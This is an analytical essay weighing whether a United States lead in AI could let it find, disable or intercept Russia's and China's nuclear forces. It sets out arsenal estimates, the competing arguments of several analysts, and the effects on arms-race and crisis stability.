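# Whether a United States AI lead would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents

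## How nuclear deterrents survive, and what disarming one would require

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. Russia and China rely on it against the United States. Analysts have begun to ask whether it would still work if the United States gained a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Such a lead might help the United States find Russia's and China's retaliatory weapons, stop the orders to fire them, or shoot them down in flight.

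Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used Russia to illustrate how deterrence limits American power in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia because Russia's leaders can raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue that matters enough to them. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect American leverage to remain limited even with a big advantage in AI, as long as deterrence survives.

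A nuclear arsenal deters attack through the threat of retaliation, so its deterrent value depends on the weapons that would still work after an enemy struck first. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. If two rivals both have this capability, striking first is suicidal, as Lalwani says.

A few warheads that an enemy can't find deter it more than hundreds whose locations it knows, so the number of warheads is a poor guide to how safe a state is. If a state keeps 1,000 warheads in places its enemy knows and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, it has ten left. A state with only 100 warheads that loses half of them has 50 left, which makes it more dangerous to attack. Numbers still matter somewhat, because every extra target uses up some of the attacker's weapons and because 1% of a big arsenal is more than 1% of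 a small one.

Nobody has settled how much retaliation is enough to deter a first strike. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make a disarming first strike feasible in the 2030s. Such a strike would destroy or block enough of a rival's force that the attacker could bear the retaliation. How much an attacker can bear depends, in pimpale's view, on its will. Some governments might accept the loss of a city or two, and a government already at war might accept more. Winter-Levy thinks a single submarine that escaped the strike would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

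### Silos, trucks, aircraft and submarines

Nuclear states protect their weapons in several ways at once, so that one enemy breakthrough does not expose everything.

A silo is a hardened underground shaft, at a known location, that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A silo missile survives partly because the shaft withstands anything but a close hit, and partly because its crew can fire it quickly. The ability to fire quickly has become the more important protection, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain why in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. One attacking missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and so can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. Russia and the United States therefore keep their silo missiles on high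 alert, and China is developing a similar posture. This is meant to allow launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. However, sensors can be wrong, and pimpale notes that several false alarms have already happened.

A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. It has little armour and survives by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China have such trucks. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads. Russia has also deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

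Bombers survive by taking off before the attack arrives, and unlike missiles, they can turn back. They are easy targets on the ground. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent drones against five Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers. Satellite images taken since then show Russia's other heavy bombers, the Tu-160s, scattered across distant bases.

Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying undetected. Radar can't penetrate seawater, so navies search for them mainly by sound, but the submarines are very quiet and the ocean is large and noisy. Most analysts regard them as the part of any arsenal safest from attack. But they are expensive to run, so most navies keep only a fraction of them at sea, and those in port are fixed targets.

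The damage a missed submarine could do depends on which country it belongs to. Winter-Levy's figure of up to 200 warheads on one submarine is too high for the boats the United States would have to hunt. Each submarine in Russia's newest class, the Borei, has 16 missiles that probably carry four warheads each, for a total of 64, though it could carry 96 warheads. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles with one warhead each. Missing one Russian submarine would be a catastrophe by any definition. A Chinese one would still put a dozen cities at risk, but a missile defence would have far fewer warheads to stop.

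### The forces in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, regularly estimates the size of each arsenal. The table's Russian figures come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and its accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese figures come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* and its accompanying table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The silo and mobile totals for both countries are sums of the individual missile types. The American warhead figures come from a summary of the FAS count, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The American bomber figures come from 2022 treaty data reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the submarine figures come from that service's *Defense Primer*.

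| | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 4,400 | 620 | 3,700 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,796 | perhaps 34 | 1,770 |
| ICBMs in silos | 126 | 343 silos, not all loaded | 400 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 198 | 132 | none |
| Nuclear bombers | 60 | 20 | 66 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Submarines normally at sea | uncertain; about 11 fit to sail | about 1 | 4–5 |

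The last row has the weakest evidence. The American figure comes from *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, a page on a military-data website, and no official number supports it. For Russia, Kristensen and colleagues estimate only that two of the 13 boats are usually in maintenance, which sets an upper limit on the number at sea but gives little indication of how many are out on a given day. The Chinese figure is based on private remarks by American officials about a boat on near-continuous patrol.

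SIPRI's numbers match those of FAS, but Kristensen and Korda write both, so the match is not independent confirmation. *Current status*, a separate estimate of Russian forces from January 2026, also lists 198 mobile launchers and 13 submarines, but its 112 silo missiles are 14 fewer than FAS counts. FAS includes 40 of the old SS-18 heavy missiles, while *Current status* lists none, but FAS also counts 26 fewer of the newer Topol-M and Yars missiles in silos.

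China's column looks odd because China is expanding its arsenal fast and has dug silos well ahead of the missiles to fill them. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had put more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, while FAS counts 320 launchers of the type that goes there. The empty silos may still be useful, because an attacker who cannot tell which ones are loaded has to aim at all of them.

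Among the smaller nuclear states, France has about 290 warheads, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 and no longer publishes its numbers. It puts its whole deterrent on four submarines and keeps at least one of them on patrol.

No treaty has limited Russian and American strategic forces since New START expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it held each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, under counting rules that left out most bomber weapons. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now. It offered to do so jointly, but the United States declined. If Russia abandoned the limits, it could put up to 60% more warheads on its existing launchers, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines could take months, and refitting the ICBMs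 could take several years. The treaty also required the two governments to exchange data on their forces. Russia has sent none since September 2022, so estimates like those above will get less reliable with time.

### Three ways to disarm a rival

Lalwani groups the ways to defeat a second-strike capability into three. The attacker can destroy the weapons before their owner uses them. It can block the launch order by disabling nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, command posts and links through which leaders detect an attack and order a response. Or it can intercept the missiles after launch. Strategists use "counterforce" to mean targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and they call a counterforce attack that destroys all of those forces a "splendid first strike".

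None of these is likely to be enough alone against a large arsenal. To destroy Russia's weapons, the United States would have to hit 126 silos and every mobile launcher, bomber base and submarine, wherever they were. The silos would be the easiest targets if their missiles were still inside, but Russia can launch those missiles within minutes. pimpale estimates that missiles from American submarines close to the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while Russian leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. If that is right, American missiles might narrowly reach the silos before Russia could launch. A submarine under the Arctic ice would not need to launch within minutes to survive.

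Blocking a launch order would help an attacker by giving its warheads time to arrive. But it would not destroy the weapons, and a crew that loses contact may regain it within hours. Russia has planned for lost communications. At Yurya, three of its mobile launchers carry a system called Sirena-M in place of a warhead, which the Federation of American Scientists believes is a backup transmitter of launch codes.

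The third method is interception. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, by pimpale's count, and one Borei submarine probably carries more warheads than that. A defence of roughly this size could matter only after the other two methods had reduced the retaliation to a handful of missiles. Although pimpale is more optimistic than most about each of the technologies, he still considers a vastly larger missile defence necessary for the whole scheme, because any real first strike will miss some weapons. The three methods therefore have to make up for one another's failures, and each additional task that must go right lowers the odds that the scheme succeeds.

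The attacks also have to start at nearly the same moment. If the attacker sinks a submarine a day before striking the silos, the missiles in those silos will probably have been launched by then. Winter-Levy compares the hunt for submarines to looking for needles in a haystack when you must find all of them simultaneously. Attacking the command network first would not avoid the problem. Russia's published deterrence policy of 2024 lists, among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia and actions against important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear how far the policy has changed actual war plans, but an attacker could hardly count on Russia not acting on it.

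### Peacetime and alert

A nuclear arsenal is much easier to destroy in peacetime because, as pimpale points out, most of it sits at known locations: missiles in silos, mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers on airfields and most submarines in port. Some of Russia's mobile brigades are even more exposed, because work on their garrisons has slowed or stalled and their vehicles are parked on temporary concrete lots. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so a surprise attack could target the storage sites as well as the launchers. In peacetime, the attacker would only have to search for the few submarines at sea, and pimpale concludes that a strike "out of the blue" is the most feasible kind.

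In an alert, states ready and disperse their nuclear forces within days or perhaps hours. Missile trucks leave their garrisons, submarines put to sea, and crews arm the bombers. If Russia sent out every mobile launcher and every submarine fit to sail, an attacker would have to track about 209 moving targets instead of a few submarines. For China, the number would be up to 138. Both numbers are upper limits, because some trucks will always be under repair, and China would first have to take warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles.

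The case that a surprise peacetime attack could disarm Russia is weaker than pimpale's summary suggests. Russia keeps its silo missiles armed and ready even in peacetime, so an attacker would have to overcome Russia's ability to launch them on warning, as well as its submarines. China had no such protection for decades, but it is building an early-warning system, and the Pentagon says China may now put warheads on the missiles of a few mobile battalions during exercises.

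A disarming strike would also be hard to time. A government is most likely to consider a nuclear first strike in a crisis or a war that is going badly, and by then its rival will probably have dispersed its nuclear forces. To attack in calmer times, it would have to choose nuclear war with no emergency to justify it, after years of secret preparation that one good spy could expose.

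## Two answers to whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Analysts disagree about whether AI would remove these obstacles. Some think a state with a large enough lead could disarm Russia or China. Their case rests partly on improvements in missiles and sensors that began before the current AI boom. Others think the deterrents will probably survive, mainly because the attacker has to succeed at everything while the defender only has to keep a few weapons.

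### Accuracy and sensors before the AI boom

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that nuclear arsenals are easier to destroy than most people assume. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) claimed that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm its rivals in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the stalemate between two rivals that both have a second-strike capability. They used a simple model of a nuclear exchange, which matches one side's warheads against the other side's weapons and estimates how many weapons survive. They concluded that the United States could conceivably disarm the long-range forces of Russia and China.

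That result depended on the rivals' weakness as well as on American strength. Russia's force had decayed since the Cold War, and China was modernising very slowly. China has since sped up. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) describes it as on course to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years. Although pimpale is sympathetic to the 2006 paper's argument, he thinks it also makes several optimistic assumptions. He mentions a similar calculation from 1983, which the United States never acted on. A secret American government study found that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, again under generous assumptions.

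*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes a more general argument. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having a lot of them. Better accuracy undermines hardening, better sensors undermine hiding, and Russia and the United States have given up much of their safety in numbers by cutting their arsenals since the Cold War.

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) summarises the evidence on accuracy, which is the stronger half of the case. In 1985, a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, the chance was about 90%, because submarines knew their own positions better and missile guidance had improved. The paper concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos.

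Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. As a rule of thumb, the explosive power needed to destroy a silo rises with the cube of the warhead's miss distance, so halving that distance cuts the power needed to one-eighth. If a small warhead explodes high enough above the ground, it can destroy a silo and produce little fallout. Lieber and Press think that this would greatly reduce the number of civilians killed, and that conventional weapons could destroy silos in some cases.

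The security scholar Jan Ludvik explains a further effect in *Article Review 88* (2017), his review of the 2017 article. Planners used to worry about "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next one heading for the same target. This made it hard to send a second warhead after one that had missed. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads sometimes fail in flight but don't miss. A warhead that fails doesn't explode near the silo, so the next one has a clear path.

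If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, one warhead aimed at each of Russia's 126 silos would leave about 13 intact. Two per silo would leave about one intact. Three per silo would give the attacker roughly an 88% chance of destroying them all, and would use 378 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. With the submarine warheads of 1985, two per silo would have left more than 100 intact. But the calculation only covers missiles still in their silos when the warheads arrive, and Russia plans to launch on warning of an attack.

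The evidence on sensors is weaker. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get the data to commanders much faster. To show what this equipment could do, they mapped how much of North Korea's road network it could watch. Ludvik finds the analysis impressive but notes that they admit in a footnote that the results can't be applied directly to countries as big as Russia and China. Because of secrecy, they had to rely on evidence about submarines from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. As Ludvik says, this shows how vulnerable submarines were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

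Other scholars support them on the history. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), argued that American intelligence had tracked both submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

Even so, Lieber and Press did not say in 2017 that the United States could disarm a great power. They expected the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable forces, but weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle. They advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. They listed AI among several technologies that would add to the effect of accuracy and sensing, while later writers have given it the main role.

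### Superintelligence and the "strategic monopoly"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and then disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt this claim but explain why someone might believe it. If only one country had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that country could put the equivalent of tens of millions of brilliant scientists to work on weapons, and add tens of millions more with each new data centre.

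Because this argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, it is hard to refute, but it also gives military planners little to check. If a critic shows that today's sensors wouldn't find a submarine, supporters can reply that superintelligent AI would invent better sensors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, defines success more carefully, distinguishing two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the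 nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy.

They think several inventions might produce a strategic monopoly: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, a way of locating every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation. They also list AI-generated deception that hides an attacker's intentions, and weapons nobody has thought of yet. They don't estimate how likely an AI leader would be to develop any of these, but they expect rivals to consider sabotaging AI projects to prevent such a monopoly.

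A country could gain a great deal from AI without disarming any other country. Goldstein and Salib think an AI superpower could win proxy wars, which are wars in third countries where neither nuclear power's survival is at stake. Nuclear deterrence did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. A country that lost the AI race might therefore lose much of its influence abroad but still be able to defend its own territory.

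### Pimpale's argument from cost

Govind Pimpale, who wrote the blog post quoted above, is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six things an attacker must achieve at the same time, then describes equipment that would help with each. One of the six is overcoming the nuclear taboo, leaders' moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

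| What the attacker must do | How Pimpale thinks an AI leader could do it |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Submarine missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes; cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to detect them, underwater drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
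| Destroy all silos | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Intercept the surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Precise, low-yield warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Pimpale's central claim is that cost, rather than physics, has kept all six out of reach. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a weapon divided by what the other side spent on it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is ten, so the defender can't afford to keep up with the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would be one-tenth, and the defender could outbuild the attacker.

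He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Only the country with the AI lead would get this saving, so it could afford several enormous military projects at once. A rival building more silos or trucks might pay more for each one than the attacker would pay to counter it.

The forecast depends first on how much of the cost of hardware is mental work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, administration, sales and legal work take 21–22%, and the direct cost of making and launching things takes the remaining 31–51%. If AI made everything except the direct work free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A factor of ten would also require cutting the direct costs by about 70–80%. Those costs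 include welding, assembly and materials, and Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

He answers that parts are expensive for the same reason rockets are. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, and AI could reduce both costs. This makes savings beyond a factor of three believable. But any state, including a rival, could spread the design cost without AI by ordering thousands of star trackers.

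A tenfold cut in interceptor costs might not be enough, either. It would bring Pimpale's $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His example of a winning defence requires a hundredfold cut.

The argument also depends on progress in software carrying over to hardware. Pimpale cites data showing that AI has improved at roughly the same rate across fields, and notes that AI companies have begun training models in electrical engineering. But in his longer post, he calls automated hardware design "more speculative", because the AI of early 2026 had poor vision and often made mistakes about physical objects. He blames a shortage of training data, since people rarely write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects companies to buy the data once doing so is worthwhile.

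Even a perfect AI designer would have to wait for experiments. Pimpale mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If physical tests take up a fifth of a development programme's time, doing all the thinking instantly would make the programme at most five times faster.

Pimpale also assumes that his scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038 and that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace until then. In this scenario, AI can do most programming and routine office work, though it may not be superintelligent. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need another two to five years to build what it needs. A lead gained in 2035 would therefore begin to threaten deterrents sometime between 2037 and 2040.

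The size of the lead may be the weakest premise. Pimpale's cost example assumes that the leader's costs collapse while the rival's stay fixed. But in his scenario China also uses AI throughout its defence industry, and Russia uses freely available models that are several years behind, so their costs would fall too, but later. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which is too short for a plan that takes years. He expects one country to pull ahead as AI companies become more secretive and AI speeds up its own development, but he is very unsure which. China's stronger industry would help it if progress takes longer.

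Pimpale also considers whether the leader would keep its plans secret. A secret programme could disguise weapons in orbit as, say, a data centre, and would give the rival less time to respond. But espionage could expose it, and the secrecy is only useful if the leader actually starts a nuclear war. An open programme might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but the rival would also see the threat and start work on countermeasures. Pimpale concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against retaliation, but still thinks the country with better AI would win the contest of measure and countermeasure because it could produce new designs faster.

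### Why the deterrents might survive

Lalwani and Winter-Levy set out their view in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, and at more length in the March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They accept that AI would help an attacker. Winter-Levy calls the search for mobile launchers a classic job for AI, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. But he argues that being much better at finding weapons isn't enough, because the attacker needs to be close to certain of getting all of them.

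The numbers support his view when the rival is on alert. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of Russia's roughly 209 dispersed trucks and submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 12% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need to destroy each target with 99.95% reliability. Pimpale is considering a surprise attack in peacetime, so the two sides are partly describing different scenarios.

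Lalwani and Winter-Levy also expect rivals to respond, often cheaply. Russia and China could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. None of these measures requires AI as good as America's. Winter-Levy admits that states don't always respond in time. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy tracked them well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but he thinks this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. He also thinks nuclear states would have to be unusually careless to ignore a new threat when their survival is at stake.

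Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that AI will help states deceive each other as well as watch each other. As Lalwani presents his argument, a defender could use AI to plan deceptions good enough to offset the attacker's better view of the battlefield. To claim it had found every weapon, an attacker would also have to claim it had seen through every decoy. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI deception as a threat to deterrence because an attacker could use it to hide its preparations. Deception could therefore help either side before a first strike, and it isn't obvious which would gain more.

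Geist's second argument is that some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve them grows so fast with their size that no realistic computer could finish. Suppose ten identical trucks, some carrying real missiles and some carrying dummies, drive into a tunnel and come out later in an unknown order. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks that went in with the ones that came out, and with 20 trucks there are more than two billion billion. This example shows only how quickly possibilities multiply. Software often finds good answers without checking every possibility, and a recognisable dent in one truck would rule out many of them. Geist's argument is stronger if the attacker needs the exact answer than if a good guess is enough. Winter-Levy also relays the argument in the interview, but isn't sure he would go as far as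 Geist.

Goldstein and Salib emphasise how simple nuclear weapons are. The first ones contained no computers, and a missile can still deliver a warhead with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. They say nobody can hack the American weapons directly, because the weapons are not networked. The systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to hack. They think the most common mistake people make when discussing AI is to underrate what it will do, and the next most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

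Simplicity protects well against hacking, but it answers only part of Aschenbrenner's claim, because the drones he describes would find the weapons and physically destroy them. Goldstein and Salib rely on other obstacles to a physical attack, such as the secrecy of the weapons' locations and the difficulty of hearing a submarine through churning seawater. They are unsure whether these obstacles would stop AGI. If the obstacles looked likely to fail, nuclear states could take desperate measures, such as rigging their missiles to launch automatically or threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile and wreck the climate. Missile defence could not stop such a detonation, because the bombs would go off on the state's own territory.

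Leaders might also refuse to attack even if they could win. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack and did not want to start another war. Ludvik looked at past crises in which a great power might have been able to disarm a small nuclear state, and none ended in a disarming strike. Allies, geography, moral norms and fear of conventional retaliation all played a part. But at the time, such a strike would have killed enormous numbers of people. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield weapons would weaken this restraint, because governments do start wars that kill tens of thousands.

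### A plan that nobody can rehearse

No government could fully rehearse a disarming strike. It can't sink a rival's submarines to see whether the method works. Winter-Levy points out that it also can't safely test malware on a rival's command network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to build a model of the network instead, and the model would be only as accurate as the government's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

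By a statistical rule of thumb, a series of trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. A government that wanted 95% confidence that its plan would fail less than 1% of the time would need about 300 rehearsals without a failure, but it would not have any rehearsals of a complete first strike.

The United States could test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. It could fire missiles at practice targets, and it could track a rival's submarines for years, sending its own submarine to check its predictions of where they were. A long record of correct predictions would be strong evidence about the rival's behaviour in peacetime, but a sensible rival would keep some decoys, routes and backup radios unused until a war. Testing the parts separately also wouldn't show whether they work together. For example, a cyberattack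 that began a few minutes too early could alert the crews it was meant to paralyse.

Pimpale relies on missile defence to compensate for such mistakes, but the interceptors would also be facing a full nuclear attack for the first time. Retaliation under attack is unrehearsed too, and much of it might fail. But the defender can tolerate many more failures than the attacker, whose plan leaves room for very few.

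Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials reported that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubts that he would simply believe it, or that he would risk American cities on it even if he did. I find her point hard to answer for a cautious leader, but it doesn't apply to one who trusts the report enough to act on it.

 A president who trusted the system too much, or who expected the rival to attack anyway, might decide differently.

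### Where the two views part

Both sides expect AI to get better at picking weapons out of sensor data. Pimpale thinks that enough satellites and underwater drones would make the search nearly complete, and that cost is the only obstacle. Winter-Levy doubts that even a huge network could follow every quiet submarine through a noisy ocean. If submarines give off too weak a signal to detect, cheaper satellites won't help. Sensors can clearly pick up mobile launchers, so the dispute over them is about whether netting and decoys can keep fooling the observer.

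Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree more about whether an attacker could block the launch order. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a warning system outright, and hopes only that one could confuse or slow it. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, and also the hardest to assess. He agrees that it might buy the attacker time. They disagree about whether the attacker could do anything decisive during a short delay.

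Pimpale's case depends most on intercepting missiles, and he believes AI could make interceptors cheap enough to build in vast numbers. Winter-Levy says most experts think missile defence favours the side firing the missiles, which can add decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors. If Winter-Levy is right, Pimpale's plan fails even if the search for submarines succeeds.

The last disagreement is about speed. Pimpale expects the AI leader to design new weapons faster than its rival can design countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armed forces to adopt new technology slowly, but they accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. How soon a rival responds also depends on what it can see. Russia and China would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors going into orbit, and could start to respond before the system was finished. They might not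 notice if the United States got much better at analysing the data it already collects.

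## Whether an American lead would be dangerous even if no deterrent failed

Russia and China would have to respond to an American lead in AI before anyone knew whether it could disarm them. Goldstein and Salib describe a dilemma. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the AI race won't "rule the world", because its rivals can still destroy it. If AI breaks deterrence, the world is in grave danger whoever wins. They conclude that the survival of deterrence matters more than which country builds AGI first.

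Goldstein and Salib expect that even if deterrence survived, the winner of an AI race would start more proxy wars, because it could usually win them. They think the danger of all-out nuclear war might not rise much as long as the winner left the territory of other nuclear states alone. If the United States lost, for example, it probably couldn't make a credible nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. By the same reasoning, if China lost, it would be safe from invasion but might have to give up its claims there. This is only reassuring if both sides agree about which disputes are worth a nuclear war. China's government regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it could see a war over Taiwan as an attack on China, while the United States saw it as the defence of a partner.

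If deterrence broke, the leading country would soon have the only usable nuclear arsenal, and could demand tribute or annex territory. Before that happened, threatened states would take dangerous precautions. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones made the president easy to assassinate, the government might give more people the power to launch, and any of them could make a mistake or go rogue. That danger would affect everyone, whichever country led. But the harm from the leading country's unchecked power would depend on which country it was, so people who trust the United States more than China have a reason to reject the claim that a lead would be equally dangerous whoever wins.

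The dilemma also leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which a deterrent would still work but the state that owns it is no longer sure it would. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the countermeasures he expects from nuclear states would amount to an arms race, which is expensive and makes the rivals more hostile. Some of the precautions also cause accidents. Missile trucks are harder to target when they drive faster, but they are more likely to crash. Crews that use their radios less are harder to find, but a correction is also less likely to reach them.

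### Why doubt is enough

A government cannot test its deterrent against a real American attack, so it has to guess how many of its weapons would survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's weapons might undermine mutual assured destruction, an idea they take from Geist and Andrew Lohn.

The impression could easily be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how people often overrate a technology during early hype and later underrate it. The article is mainly about the armed forces that use the technology. But a rival knows even less about how well it works, so an American tracking system that missed half its targets could still frighten Russia. American leaders could also believe they were safer from retaliation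 than they were.

Doubts about a deterrent cause two problems. Crisis instability means that a state sees an advantage in striking first when war seems possible. Arms-race instability means that a state sees an advantage in building more weapons in ordinary times, which leads its rival to do the same.

The risk of an arms race and the risk of early launch in a crisis are worth separating because reducing one can increase the other. If China built 200 more mobile launchers, the United States might respond with more warheads, leaving both countries poorer. But China would have less reason to fire early in a crisis, since more of its missiles would survive an attack. Launch on warning costs much less than a bigger arsenal and gives the rival less to match, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. A state short of money or time will be tempted to adopt it, even though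 it is more dangerous in a crisis.

The article in the *Texas National Security Review* reaches a similar conclusion about AI. Other things being equal, the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take risks such as letting software run its early-warning system. But it also gives reasons to think that people exaggerate these risks. Armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders don't like to give up control over nuclear escalation. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

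These are good reasons to doubt that a confident nuclear power would hand its warning system to a machine, but they are less convincing for a frightened one. The article accepts that armed forces that truly fear decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off their leaders, might in theory be more willing to automate. An American lead would make Russia and China fear such an attack.

An AI lead confined to drones and battlefield software could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. If AI made conventional war much faster, the weaker side might expect to lose before its leaders had time to think. The article suggests that such a state might adopt launch on warning, or let local commanders fire nuclear weapons without further orders.

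### When a state would launch first

A simple calculation shows how vulnerability affects the decision to launch. Suppose that in a crisis a state's leaders think there is a probability *p* that their rival is about to attack. If they launch and no attack was coming, they have started a needless nuclear war, at a cost *C*. If they wait and the attack comes, they suffer an extra loss *V*, compared with what they would have suffered by launching first. On average, launching costs (1 − *p*) × *C* more than it needed to, and waiting costs *p* × *V* more. Launching is therefore the better choice when

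*p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*).

If *C* is 100 and *V* is 1, the leaders should launch only when they are more than 99% sure that an attack is coming. Raising *V* to 25 lowers the threshold to 80%, and raising it to 100 lowers the threshold to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *C* or *V*. *V* is small for a state whose weapons would survive an attack, because that state can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Better American tracking would raise *V* for Russia or China even if the United States never meant to attack.

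It might also raise *p*. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An officer in his position is more likely to believe an alarm if an attack already seemed plausible.

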